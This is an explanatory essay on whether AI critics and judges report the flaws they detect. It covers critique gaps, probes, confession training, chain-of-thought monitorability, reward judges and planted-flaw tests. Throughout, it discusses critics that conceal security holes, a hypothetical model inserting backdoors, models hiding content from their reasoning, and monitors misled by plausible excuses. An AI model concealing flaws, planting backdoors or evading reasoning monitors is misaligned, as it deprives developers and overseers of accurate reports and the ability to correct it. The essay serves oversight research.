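A negative gap is possible because someone checks each critique before it counts, while the verdict goes unchecked. Without that outside check, the gap would seem odd, since a model that can say what is wrong with an answer should also be able to tell that something is wrong.

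In the published reading-comprehension example, an answer consists of choices for two questions with four options each. A valid critique says which choice is wrong and gives the right one. If exactly one choice is wrong, a critic guessing at random is right with probability

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

Suppose a model can only guess which answer is flawed in each of 60 mixed pairs, and its verdicts pick the good answer in 30. Its critiques are also guesses, but 10 happen to name the real flaw, and the check rejects the other 50. Choosing by critique gets those 10 pairs right, plus half of the other 50 by chance, for a total of 35. The gap (verdict accuracy minus critique accuracy) is therefore negative, even though the model was only guessing.

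Saunders and colleagues described this as a search against the checker, and saw it as an advantage of having a person involved. But lucky guesses raise the critique score, so the gap can understate what a model knows and doesn't say. They suggested replacing the person's judgement with the model's own estimate of whether its critique was helpful. They suspected that this would make the negative gaps positive, but did not test it. Critiques might also do better than verdicts because writing a critique helps a model think.

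In one variant on summaries, the model wrote eight critiques of each answer, and a person saw only the one that the model rated most helpful. This led to better choices of answer than a single critique did. Having the person judge all eight and go by the most serious valid flaw worked better still, but apparently not as well as the model's verdict. When the model's helpfulness scores replaced the person, eight critiques had no clear advantage over one, and the results were noisy.

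Some of the original gap therefore came from using only one critique. If a flaw turns up in one critique out of eight, the critic can state it, although the critic may have guessed it by luck.

### Three explanations for a positive gap

Suppose a critic consistently gives the payroll patch a low score, and gives similar patches with a permission check a high one. Its critiques never mention permissions. There are at least three possible explanations:

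- The critic detects that the check is missing but cannot put this into words.
- The critic reacts to something that tends to accompany security holes, such as careless formatting. It has no flaw to cite.
- The critic detects the missing check and could describe it, but doesn't.

Only the last case is concealment, because only that critic leaves out something it could have reported to the developer. The omission need not be deliberate.

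The size of the gap cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing one thing at a time might:

| Change | Cannot put it into words | Reacts to formatting | Could state it but doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the permission check and keep the careless formatting | Score rises | Score stays low | Score rises |
| Tidy the formatting and keep the hole | Score stays low | Score rises | Score stays low |
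| Tell the critic to report every flaw, without hinting at permissions | Still doesn't name the hole | Still doesn't name the hole | May name the hole |

The instruction is the least reliable of these tests. A critic trying to get the patch accepted may ignore the instruction, and would then look like one that can't describe the hole. Training the critic to name more flaws might work better, but could also teach it to describe flaws it previously couldn't.

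The 3-SAT result is useful because Saunders and colleagues could rule out one correlate of flaws. A model judging summaries might recognise a careless writer, but 3-SAT has no human writer. Difficulty in finding words is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that has identified the failed clause only has to copy it out. The model may have detected that the solution was probably wrong without locating the failure, perhaps from some statistical pattern in the puzzle.

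The measurement also assumes that the verdict is honest. To get the payroll patch accepted, a critic can give it a high score and not mention permissions. The gap is then zero because the verdict and critique agree, so a small gap doesn't prove that a critic reports what it finds.

### Noticed in the reasoning, missing from the answer

In the mathematics benchmark described earlier, models sometimes rejected an invalid proof without correctly explaining what was wrong. This is a rough modern counterpart to the gap, but some of those rejections may have been lucky guesses, and the benchmark doesn't show what the models had detected.

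Recommendation requests provide more direct evidence. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 requests that each contained a faulty premise. For instance, one user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type size. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the fault in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer. This happened in 26.9% of the cases where the model had identified a fault in its reasoning. The rate rose to 73% when the fault was that the request left out necessary information.

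These models put the fault into words and then left it out of the answer, so the omission isn't explained by inability or by reliance on a correlate. But their task was to make recommendations, and a model that notices a user hasn't said what kind of film they like may sensibly recommend a popular one without mentioning the gap. A critic has less reason to leave out a fault, because its job is to report them. The AI judges that scored the responses may also have got some of these cases wrong. In a check on 500 final answers, two people agreed with the judges 82.6% of the time.

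A model may also notice an omission and consider it acceptable. *DistressBench* (2026), a study of replies to people in crisis, tested whether 22 models could tell text that met a criterion from text that didn't, when their own earlier replies had failed to meet it. The models failed this test in only 4.1% of cases, but their written justifications explicitly endorsed the omission in 39.4% of cases when the reply lacked practical resources, and in 5.3% when it lacked compassion. The study notes that these later judgements don't explain why the models left the material out. A payroll critic might likewise see that the patch has no permission check and say nothing because it assumes that only payroll staff can open the page. It would be wrong about how serious the flaw is, but it would not be hiding a flaw it considered serious.

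Asking a model afterwards what it knows can be misleading too. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), the task is to find a total in dollars, but no price is given. The model correctly replied that it couldn't work out the total when the question included an irrelevant fact about the seller's birthplace, but when the question included an invented price of $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment. The first reply shows that the model could recognise that the price was missing, but not that it noticed the problem while using the invented price. It may also have taken the $3 as a price it was meant to assume.

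### What internal states can show

Researchers can also study a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of what it writes. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models know more facts than they express. They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question *q* and scoring method *S*,

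*K*(*q*, *S*) = (correct–incorrect pairs in which *S* scores the correct answer higher) / (all such pairs)

If *S* ranks a question's correct answer above three of its four incorrect answers, *K* is 3/4. The researchers compared a probe with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two measured how likely the model was to generate the answer, and the third measured how likely it was to output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average *K* is significantly higher than that of every output score.

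They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe did better in every model, with an average relative improvement of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

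This suggests that even a model's verdict can reflect less information than the model holds, and that asking for eight critiques, or a thousand, may not bring out all of it. But recalling who married whom is very different from finding a security hole, so the result may not carry over to critiques.

Probes can also detect mistakes in reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe scored above 0.9 for five of nine models, reaching 0.977 for one with 72 billion parameters, but only 0.669 for one with 7 billion. On one small model it scored 0.953, while a method that generates five solutions and checks whether they agree scored 0.823. The paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic,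 not causal", meaning that it predicts errors but doesn't drive what the model does.

A probe can show that a critic's hidden states contain information about a flaw, but the critic may never have used it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 64 open-weight judges and left this question open. On comparisons designed to fool the judges, a probe agreed with people more often than the judges' own verdicts did. This advantage occurred mainly where superficial features of the answers strongly predicted the human choice, and it largely disappeared on tasks without such features. In many of these cases, the probe may therefore have detected features that merely correlate with the human choice, much as a critic might react to formatting.

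*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides some support for the idea that a model can detect something and fail to express it. The researchers found a compact part of the network that evaluates answers, but the reliability of a judgement also depends on how that evaluation reaches the model's output word. The same evaluation can therefore produce different verdicts under different answer formats. However, this evidence covers only scores and choices, and describing a flaw in a sentence is harder.

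Other results suggest that probes add little to what an overseer could learn without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding models' hidden states to their outputs improved error prediction by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. The smallest gains came on a task where the outputs alone already predicted errors almost perfectly. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes built for a particular model. If a predictor can do equally well without looking inside the model, the probe may only be detecting that a question is hard.

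To look for withheld flaws, researchers could train a probe on programs with planted permission holes and run it while the critic reads the payroll patch. If the probe signalled a hole and the critique mentioned only the date, the developer would have good reason to inspect the permissions. The researchers would still have to change the formatting and the permission check separately to learn which one the probe was responding to. Even if it was responding to the hole, they would not know whether the critic could not describe it or chose not to.

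### Training models to report their own faults

If a model can state a fault but doesn't, a different reward might lead it to do so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions do not lower the reward for the original answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets a model collect a reward for turning itself in while keeping any reward it gained by misbehaving.

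In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote numbers after its sentences as if it had counted the words, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the length requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

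OpenAI attributes almost all of the failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. In another experiment, researchers deliberately used a reward model that was easy to fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the reward model, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same reward model scored them.

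A company could adapt the method by asking a critic, after each review, whether it had noticed any serious flaws it left out. If the critic then mentioned the permission hole, the developer could test the claim like any other. The confession would be useful even if nobody knew why the critic had omitted the hole.

Training might not work as well for this kind of omission. OpenAI thinks confessions tend to be honest because giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the reward model. But a critic can conceal a flaw just by answering "no", and a reward model that hasn't found the flaw itself has no evidence against that answer. Planting flaws would help, but researchers would still need to know whether the critic had detected them. Otherwise they would punish critics that honestly answered "no" because they had missed the flaw. OpenAI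 presents its work on confessions as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Whether reasoning still shows what a model noticed

A model's written reasoning can show that it noticed a flaw, as in the recommendation study. If a critic writes in its reasoning that any employee could open the salary export but mentions only the date in its critique, the developer has good evidence that the critic noticed the access flaw and was able to describe it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

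The absence of a flaw from a critic's reasoning is much weaker evidence about whether the critic knew of it. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, mentioned earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Exame also describes an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint were faithful by other measures. An overseer who searches a critic's reasoning for the word "permission" could likewise miss a more indirect sign that the critic had noticed the hole.

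Models have also become much better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In early 2026, OpenAI considered it good news that models could hardly do this even when told to. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was of moderate length. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in only 1.7% and 16.1% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these figures from OpenAI's documentation.

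The UK's AI Security Institute has seen similar changes in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

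Models can also now do more without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. An experienced developer would probably need less than 40 minutes to notice a missing permission check, though mathematics and code review are hard to compare. A critic with this ability might detect the missing check without leaving any written trace of it.

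OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what causes these changes. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make them better at controlling their written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable. Neither ability shows that any critic is withholding flaws, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not be inclined to.

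Even reasoning that contains the relevant facts can mislead whoever reads it. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw a record of that model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the model's full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or say how many records the comparison covered. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses. A critic's reasoning might similarly mention the missing permission check and then argue that it doesn't matter, and a monitor that accepted the argument would not report the flaw to the developer.

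## Whether it matters what the critique is used for

Suppose the payroll critic rejects the patch because of the permission hole but writes only about the date error. The harm depends on how the company uses the review. A developer might use it to find flaws to fix or to decide whether to release the patch. The company might also use it to choose between two patches or to train the model that writes patches.

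### Finding a flaw to fix

The unfaithful critique does little damage if a developer just wants something to fix, because the developer can test and correct the date error without relying on the critic's verdict. At worst, the developer spends an afternoon on dates when working on permissions was more important.

For a developer trying to fix errors, a critique can be more useful than a correct verdict, since a bare rejection doesn't show what to fix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven AI judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. On 245 difficult pairs, between 44% and 92% of a judge's correct verdicts came with an explanation that supported them, depending on the judge. These rates came from small samples, and the 95% interval for the lowest was 11% to 78%.

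Models can also use critiques to revise their own work. Saunders and colleagues had models rewrite their summaries, either directly or after reading a critique. Critiques seemed to help the larger models, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several rewrites without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges advise models on their answers to medical and scientific questions. Each judge first read the grading criteria and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight. It then wrote its advice without seeing the criteria. One round of revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The researchers did not need to know whether the advice reflected the judge's real reasons. But the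 judge had seen the criteria another model would use to grade the result, an advantage that a critic of a new patch would lack.

When nobody tests the repair, the process can still depend on a model's verdict about whether the repair worked. Saunders and colleagues' models kept a rewrite only if they estimated that it was less likely to contain flaws than the original. A developer who tests the repair by opening January's file doesn't need such an estimate.

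### Approving an answer

Confirming the date error doesn't settle whether to release the patch. The company needs a rule for that decision, and how much the critic's verdict affects it depends on the rule.

If the company releases a patch once developers have corrected every confirmed flaw, the payroll patch goes live with its permission hole. If the company also waits for the critic to accept the repaired patch, a critic that rejected it because of the hole would reject it again after the developer corrected the date, and the hole would stay out of the live system. The verdict would protect the company even though the critique misled the developer.

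But the developer now has a rejected patch and no remaining flaw to test. Suppose this happens with 100 patches. In 20 of them the critic has detected a serious hole that it didn't mention, and in the other 80 it is reacting to a note that a trainee wrote the code. The company releases 20 unsafe patches if it overrides the critic and holds up 80 sound ones if it accepts its rejections. Faithful critiques would let developers test the 20 holes and disregard the complaints about trainees, which they can't do by checking only the stated flaws.

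Neither rule catches a critic that accepts a flawed patch, perhaps because someone claimed in a note that an expert had approved it. The developer then has no objection to check.

The way a company asks for approval can also make a critic more lenient. Zhang and colleagues compared judging an answer against one criterion at a time with judging it against all the criteria at once. When the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, assessed all the criteria at once, it passed more answers that met a criterion but also more that didn't. It was more lenient at every point in the list, though less so near the end. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A weak critic checking the payroll patch against twenty requirements at once might therefore approve permissions it would have rejected if asked about them alone.

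### Choosing between two answers

Suppose two models have each written a payroll patch. Patch A stops the export a day early, misspells a button label and takes a minute to run. Patch B works smoothly but lets any employee download everyone's salary. The developer rates the harm of A's flaws at 2, 1 and 2 points, and would rate B's flaw at 10. The critic lists all three flaws in A and none in B.

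| | Harm from A | Harm from B | Patch the developer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the flaws | 5 | 10 | A |
| The flaws the critic lists | 5 | 0 | B |

Every criticism is true and the developer confirms each one, but the choice still reverses, and the company releases the patch that exposes the salaries. Checking the three flaws more carefully would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. This is another case of filtered evidence, but here the silence about B counts in B's favour while the true statements count against A.

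If both patches also had a flaw worth 3 points that the critic never mentioned, the difference between them would stay the same and the developer could still choose correctly. Omissions matter to the comparison when the unmentioned flaws are worse in one patch than in the other. If the developer were instead deciding whether to approve a patch, the unmentioned flaw would matter in either one.

A critic can also bias a comparison through the weight it gives each fact. Suppose patch A runs faster and patch B has clearer documentation. A critic that favours A's author can write that speed matters most in payroll software. If the same author had written B instead, the critic could have written that documentation matters most. The developer can confirm that A is faster and B is better documented, but neither check shows why the critic ranked speed first.

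People do something similar when they hire. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs stereotypically associated with one sex. They decided that the job required whichever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths and weaknesses. When participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination, and it suggests that a company should settle its priorities for the payroll software before the critic learns who wrote each patch.

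The loan applications discussed earlier show a similar pattern: a language model weighed the same debt ratio differently depending on the applicant's religion. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave the same written justification for numerical answers ranging from 0.5 to 1.0. Checking that justification would tell a reader little about which number the model gave.

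Models can also give weight to true facts that are irrelevant. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), researchers made certain facts about people useless for predicting risk, and all four language models tested relied on them anyway. Because those facts were distributed differently between two groups, the models' choices differed between the groups, even though the models were not told who belonged to which group. Checking that each fact was true would not have corrected the choices.

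A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will detect what an answer leaves out. Li and colleagues built 139 pairs of answers without reference to the judges' mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these pairs, at 76.3%, but when the worse answer's fault was an omission, it chose the better answer only 36.7% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the third-lowest overall accuracy, scored 56.7% on omissions. Only 30 pairs tested omissions, so the judges' ranking on them is uncertain.

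Saunders and colleagues first used critiques to help people choose between answers, and treated the combined opinion of five people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the improvements from model-written critiques were small and could have been due to chance. The researchers then had people look for flaws instead.

### Setting the reward that trains another model

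In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. A company can use a critic to set the reward. Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula for tasks with a list of grading criteria. If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, the reward is

*r* = (sum of *w<sub>k</sub>* over the criteria the judge marks as met) / (sum of the positive weights)

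The formula contains the judge's verdict on each criterion and nothing from its critique.

An unstated reason can do more damage when critiques are used for training than in a single review. Suppose a critic scores payroll patches out of 10. It deducts 2 points for a date error, which it reports, and 3 points for untidy code comments, which it doesn't mention. A tidy patch with the date error scores 8, and an untidy patch without it scores 7. Both critiques are accurate, since one reports the date error and the other reports no error. But the patch with the confirmed flaw scores higher, so over thousands of rounds the coding model learns to tidy its comments.

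The company could deduct points only for flaws that a check confirms, so tidiness would stop affecting the reward. But the coding model would lose no points for the permission hole as long as the critic left it out, so training would tend to favour flaws the critic doesn't report.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied whether judges that agree with people's verdicts also give people's reasons. They used comparisons in which experts had picked the better of two answers and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and each judge listed a fixed number of reasons of its own. Another model then matched the two lists. It could pair each of the judge's reasons with only one human reason, so a single vague remark could not count several times. For each comparison the researchers calculated

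(total score of the matches) / (number of human reasons)

where each match scores between 0 and 1. They call the average over all comparisons "rationale consistency".

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred answer B and gave four reasons for their judgment. Answer A never named the product, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller, weaker o3-mini, also chose B. Of the experts' four reasons, o3 recovered three and o3-mini recovered none. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B had emoji and clear labels, and that B labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" whereas A didn't mention a limit.

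Anyone who read the two answers could confirm that last remark. But o3-mini had apparently not checked whether either answer kept to the limit. A model trained on judgements like this one might learn to claim that its advertisements are short enough instead of shortening them.

Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, though their verdicts were similarly accurate. The best of the 19 models averaged only about 0.4. A judge gets no credit for a good reason that the experts didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were false.

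Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that combined both measures:

*R* = *R*<sub>rationale</sub> × *R*<sub>outcome</sub>

The second factor is 1 if the verdict agrees with the human one and 0 otherwise. The first is higher when the judge recovers more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. At the first match, all the reasons so far are correct, and at the second match two out of three are, so

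*R*<sub>rationale</sub> = (1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42

If the second and third reasons had matched instead, the result would have been (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.29.

The larger of two judges averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks when trained with the combined reward, compared with 80.3% when rewarded only for correct verdicts. The researchers also used each version of this judge to train another model. On creative writing, the model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1%, and the model trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On a set of difficult prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

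Rewarding only the verdict also made the judge's reasons worse. The share of human reasons it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 37%. With the verdict-only reward, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues think the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. That would be similar to listing only patch A's flaws, but with praise instead of criticism. However, they did not test what had caused the verdicts.

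*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of choosing a judge by its accuracy. On one benchmark, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B picked the correct answer 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. But when they were correct, RRM-32B's explanations missed the main reasons in a reference explanation 59% of the time, and Qwen3-14B's did so 40% of the time. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests while the other kept improving. The two judges differ in more than their explanations, so this comparison alone does not establish that bad reasons caused the decline.

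A more controlled experiment started from one judge and changed only the reward. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, rewarded the judge only if its verdict was correct and its explanation matched the reference. Accuracy rose to 76.3%, and the share with the wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. A model trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge and 53.9 before training, though it did not do better on every test.

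Zhang and colleagues' results make it harder to conclude that good reasons always produce good training. They compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, always using only the verdict for the reward. Judges that wrote the critique after the verdict produced the best trained model, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings. Such a critique can't have influenced the verdict unless the judge had worked out its reasons before writing either. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

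As one explanation, the researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a mistaken verdict. The critique would then be faithful, but that faithfulness would make the reward worse. They also found that training on scores from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, even where the scores were less accurate. The training method relies on differences between several answers to the same question, and finer scores produce fewer ties.

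So improving a judge's reasons can help, but it seems to do so by changing the verdicts, which supply the reward. The experiments by Wang, Lai and their colleagues suggest that a judge trained to look for the right things is harder to exploit, but not that it must report its reasons truthfully.

### Matching people's reasons is not faithfulness

Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons resemble those of human experts, but the real reason for a verdict may be something no person would mention. A judge that wrote "I chose this answer because its label says 2025" might be faithful yet give none of the experts' reasons. Another judge might choose by the label and then list all the reasons an expert would give.

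When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for giving human-like reasons, it learned to give them, but its verdicts contradicted them. Those reasons can hardly have determined the verdicts. The researchers therefore multiplied this reward by one for correct verdicts. The combined reward requires both a human-like explanation and a correct verdict, but it doesn't require one to have led to the other.

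Lai and colleagues call their combined measure a "fidelity score", but it is less close to faithfulness than the name suggests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations. For two of the three benchmarks, the researchers told it which answer was better before asking it to explain why. Those references were therefore rationalised in the sense used here, because Gemini wrote them to fit a verdict it had been given. Training judges to match such explanations nevertheless improved the results. Gemini also graded the matches and had the fewest mismatches, perhaps partly because it had written most of the references.

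Agreement between a critique and its verdict is no better as a test of faithfulness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual study of AI judges, annotators found that only 1.8% of the judges' explanations contained reasoning that contradicted the stated conclusion. A judge that writes its reasons to fit its verdict would pass this test easily.

### Why the verdict is tempting

Despite these problems, choosing answers by a model's direct verdict can give better results than choosing them by its critiques, as in the experiment with honest and misleading summaries described earlier. In a related test, Saunders and colleagues picked the best of several summaries by how valid and severe the critiques of each one were. This worked better with four summaries than with two, but it may have worked worse with eight than with four.

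More recent judges are useful for selecting answers when they have clear criteria. Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the highest-scoring of several answers. The chosen answer beat a single ordinary answer by an average of 7.8 points when the judge had four to choose from, and by 17.2 points when it had 40. A company that only wanted better answers today would have good reason to use the scores and ignore the critiques.

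Saunders and colleagues did not think their results ruled out a use for critiques. Critiques are most likely to help where labellers all overlook the same kind of flaw. Labellers' errors on summaries may instead come from occasional carelessness, and such errors tend to average out when a model learns from enough labels.

They then consider a harder case for their position, in which the direct verdict is accurate and keeps working on new examples, and ask why developers shouldn't simply use it as the training signal. Their answer draws on Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun's 2022 argument that developers should train AI systems to follow steps people can understand, rather than only to produce good outcomes.

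Part of the argument is that some outcomes are slow or expensive to observe. It might take years to learn whether a payroll system has kept salaries private. A company that trains its coding model on outcomes will be tempted to use a substitute, such as whether anyone complains in the first month, and the model may learn to write patches whose faults take longer to appear. If developers can follow and test the steps of a security review, they can reward a good review without waiting for the outcome.

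The other part concerns new situations. A verdict model may have been right about thousands of old patches, but people can learn little from its score about how it will handle a patch unlike any of them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that it could be important to start improving understandable processes now, even if they work less well than training on outcomes.

This argument supports critiques only if they are part of the decision process. If the critic reaches its verdict in some other way and then writes a clear critique, the company still has a system trained on outcomes, with a readable explanation attached. A faithful critique could be part of that process. Alternatively, the company could ignore the critic's verdict and base its decision on the flaws that people had confirmed. The decision would then be understandable whatever had led the critic to cite those flaws.

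That second arrangement has a drawback, which Saunders and colleagues describe in the case of training. A model may be able to write a good answer without being able to explain why a worse one is worse. People who rely on its critiques then have no reason to mark the worse answer down, and training can push the model towards answers that look good to them but aren't.

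## Whether omissions can be caught without knowing the critic's reasons

A company that acts only on confirmed flaws doesn't need to know why its critic cited them, but it does need to know how many the critic leaves out. This suggests a middle position in which overseers measure a critic's omissions, or reward it for avoiding them, without finding out what produced its verdicts. The company would need to estimate the share of serious flaws that the critic both detects and reports, which is *dr* in the silence formula, and it might be able to do so from the critiques alone.

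### Planting flaws

The most direct way to estimate *dr* is to hide known flaws in answers and count how many the critic names. Suppose the payroll company removes the permission check from 50 patches and the critic reports the hole in 30 of them, so its estimated *dr* for such holes is 60%. If 30% of ordinary patches have a hole like this, a patch on which the critic reports nothing has about a 15% chance of having one. With only 50 planted holes, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so the chance that such a patch has a hole could be from 11% to 19%.

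A test with planted flaws counts a flaw the critic conceals the same as one it misses. A company can also train critics on planted flaws, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT.

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (a survey first released in 2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah, who added one technical error to each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven. Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws is much larger and covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. Most of its flawed solutions come with an expert's account of the error, so researchers can tell whether a critic named that error or merely called the solution flawed.

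Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The best model on each task named the error the expert had identified in 87% of flawed mathematics solutions, 80% of flawed medical answers and 69% of flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the expert about the first error 79% of the time when it could compare the flawed solution with a correct one. So the models had missed some errors that o3 could describe when it had a correct solution.

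The hardest task resembled checking another critic's work. The models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but did not correctly identify its errors, and had to explain what was wrong with each argument. The best model succeeded 40% of the time and human experts 26%.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that adding flaws is somewhat artificial, and that a deceptive model might make different kinds of error. Their medical questions partly avoid this problem because they use mistakes that models made on their own. But experts had to notice those mistakes to label them, so the collection can't include any that experts overlook.

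*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how planted errors can be easier to find when the correct information remains elsewhere in the paper. In one example, the researchers changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times but left the original figure in the results. In another, they reversed a statement that the training and test data didn't overlap but left a correct description elsewhere. A critic can find both errors by comparing passages, but that won't help if a paper repeats the same mistake throughout.

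A critic that omits flaws to get patches accepted poses a greater problem if it can recognise the planted ones. If the company always creates its permission holes by deleting one line, the critic can report every hole of that kind and omit subtler ones. It would then score 100% on the test, even if it reported none of the natural holes. The company could make the test flaws harder to recognise by using old patches whose flaws came to light only after release, provided the critic hasn't already read about them.

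### Asking the same critic many times

A critic that nearly always conceals a flaw may still name it occasionally, because language models choose their words partly at random. Some AI safety researchers have pointed out that an overseer can exploit these slips by asking for many critiques and checking every claim. If each critique independently has a probability *ε* of naming the flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* critiques names it is

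1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *ε* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The argument depends on whether the overseer can check what the model produces. Suppose a coding model puts a hidden backdoor in 99% of its programs. An overseer who can't recognise the backdoors gains nothing by asking for 300 programs, because they can't tell the three or so clean ones from the rest. But if one critique in 300 explains where a backdoor is, the overseer can confirm the explanation and ignore the other 299 critiques.

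The method gets expensive quickly as slips become rarer:

| How often a critique names the flaw | Chance that 300 critiques catch it | Critiques needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| Never | 0% | No number is enough |

If each check took five minutes, 300 checks would take 25 hours, although many critiques would repeat the same claims. Models can do some of the checking, as in DeepSeek's repeated verification of proofs.

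False alarms also accumulate. Suppose 300 critiques of a sound patch each make a different false claim, and the check wrongly confirms 1% of such claims. The chance that at least one passes is 95%, so the overseer would reject nearly every sound patch. If only a tenth of the critiques contained a false claim, the chance would fall to 26%.

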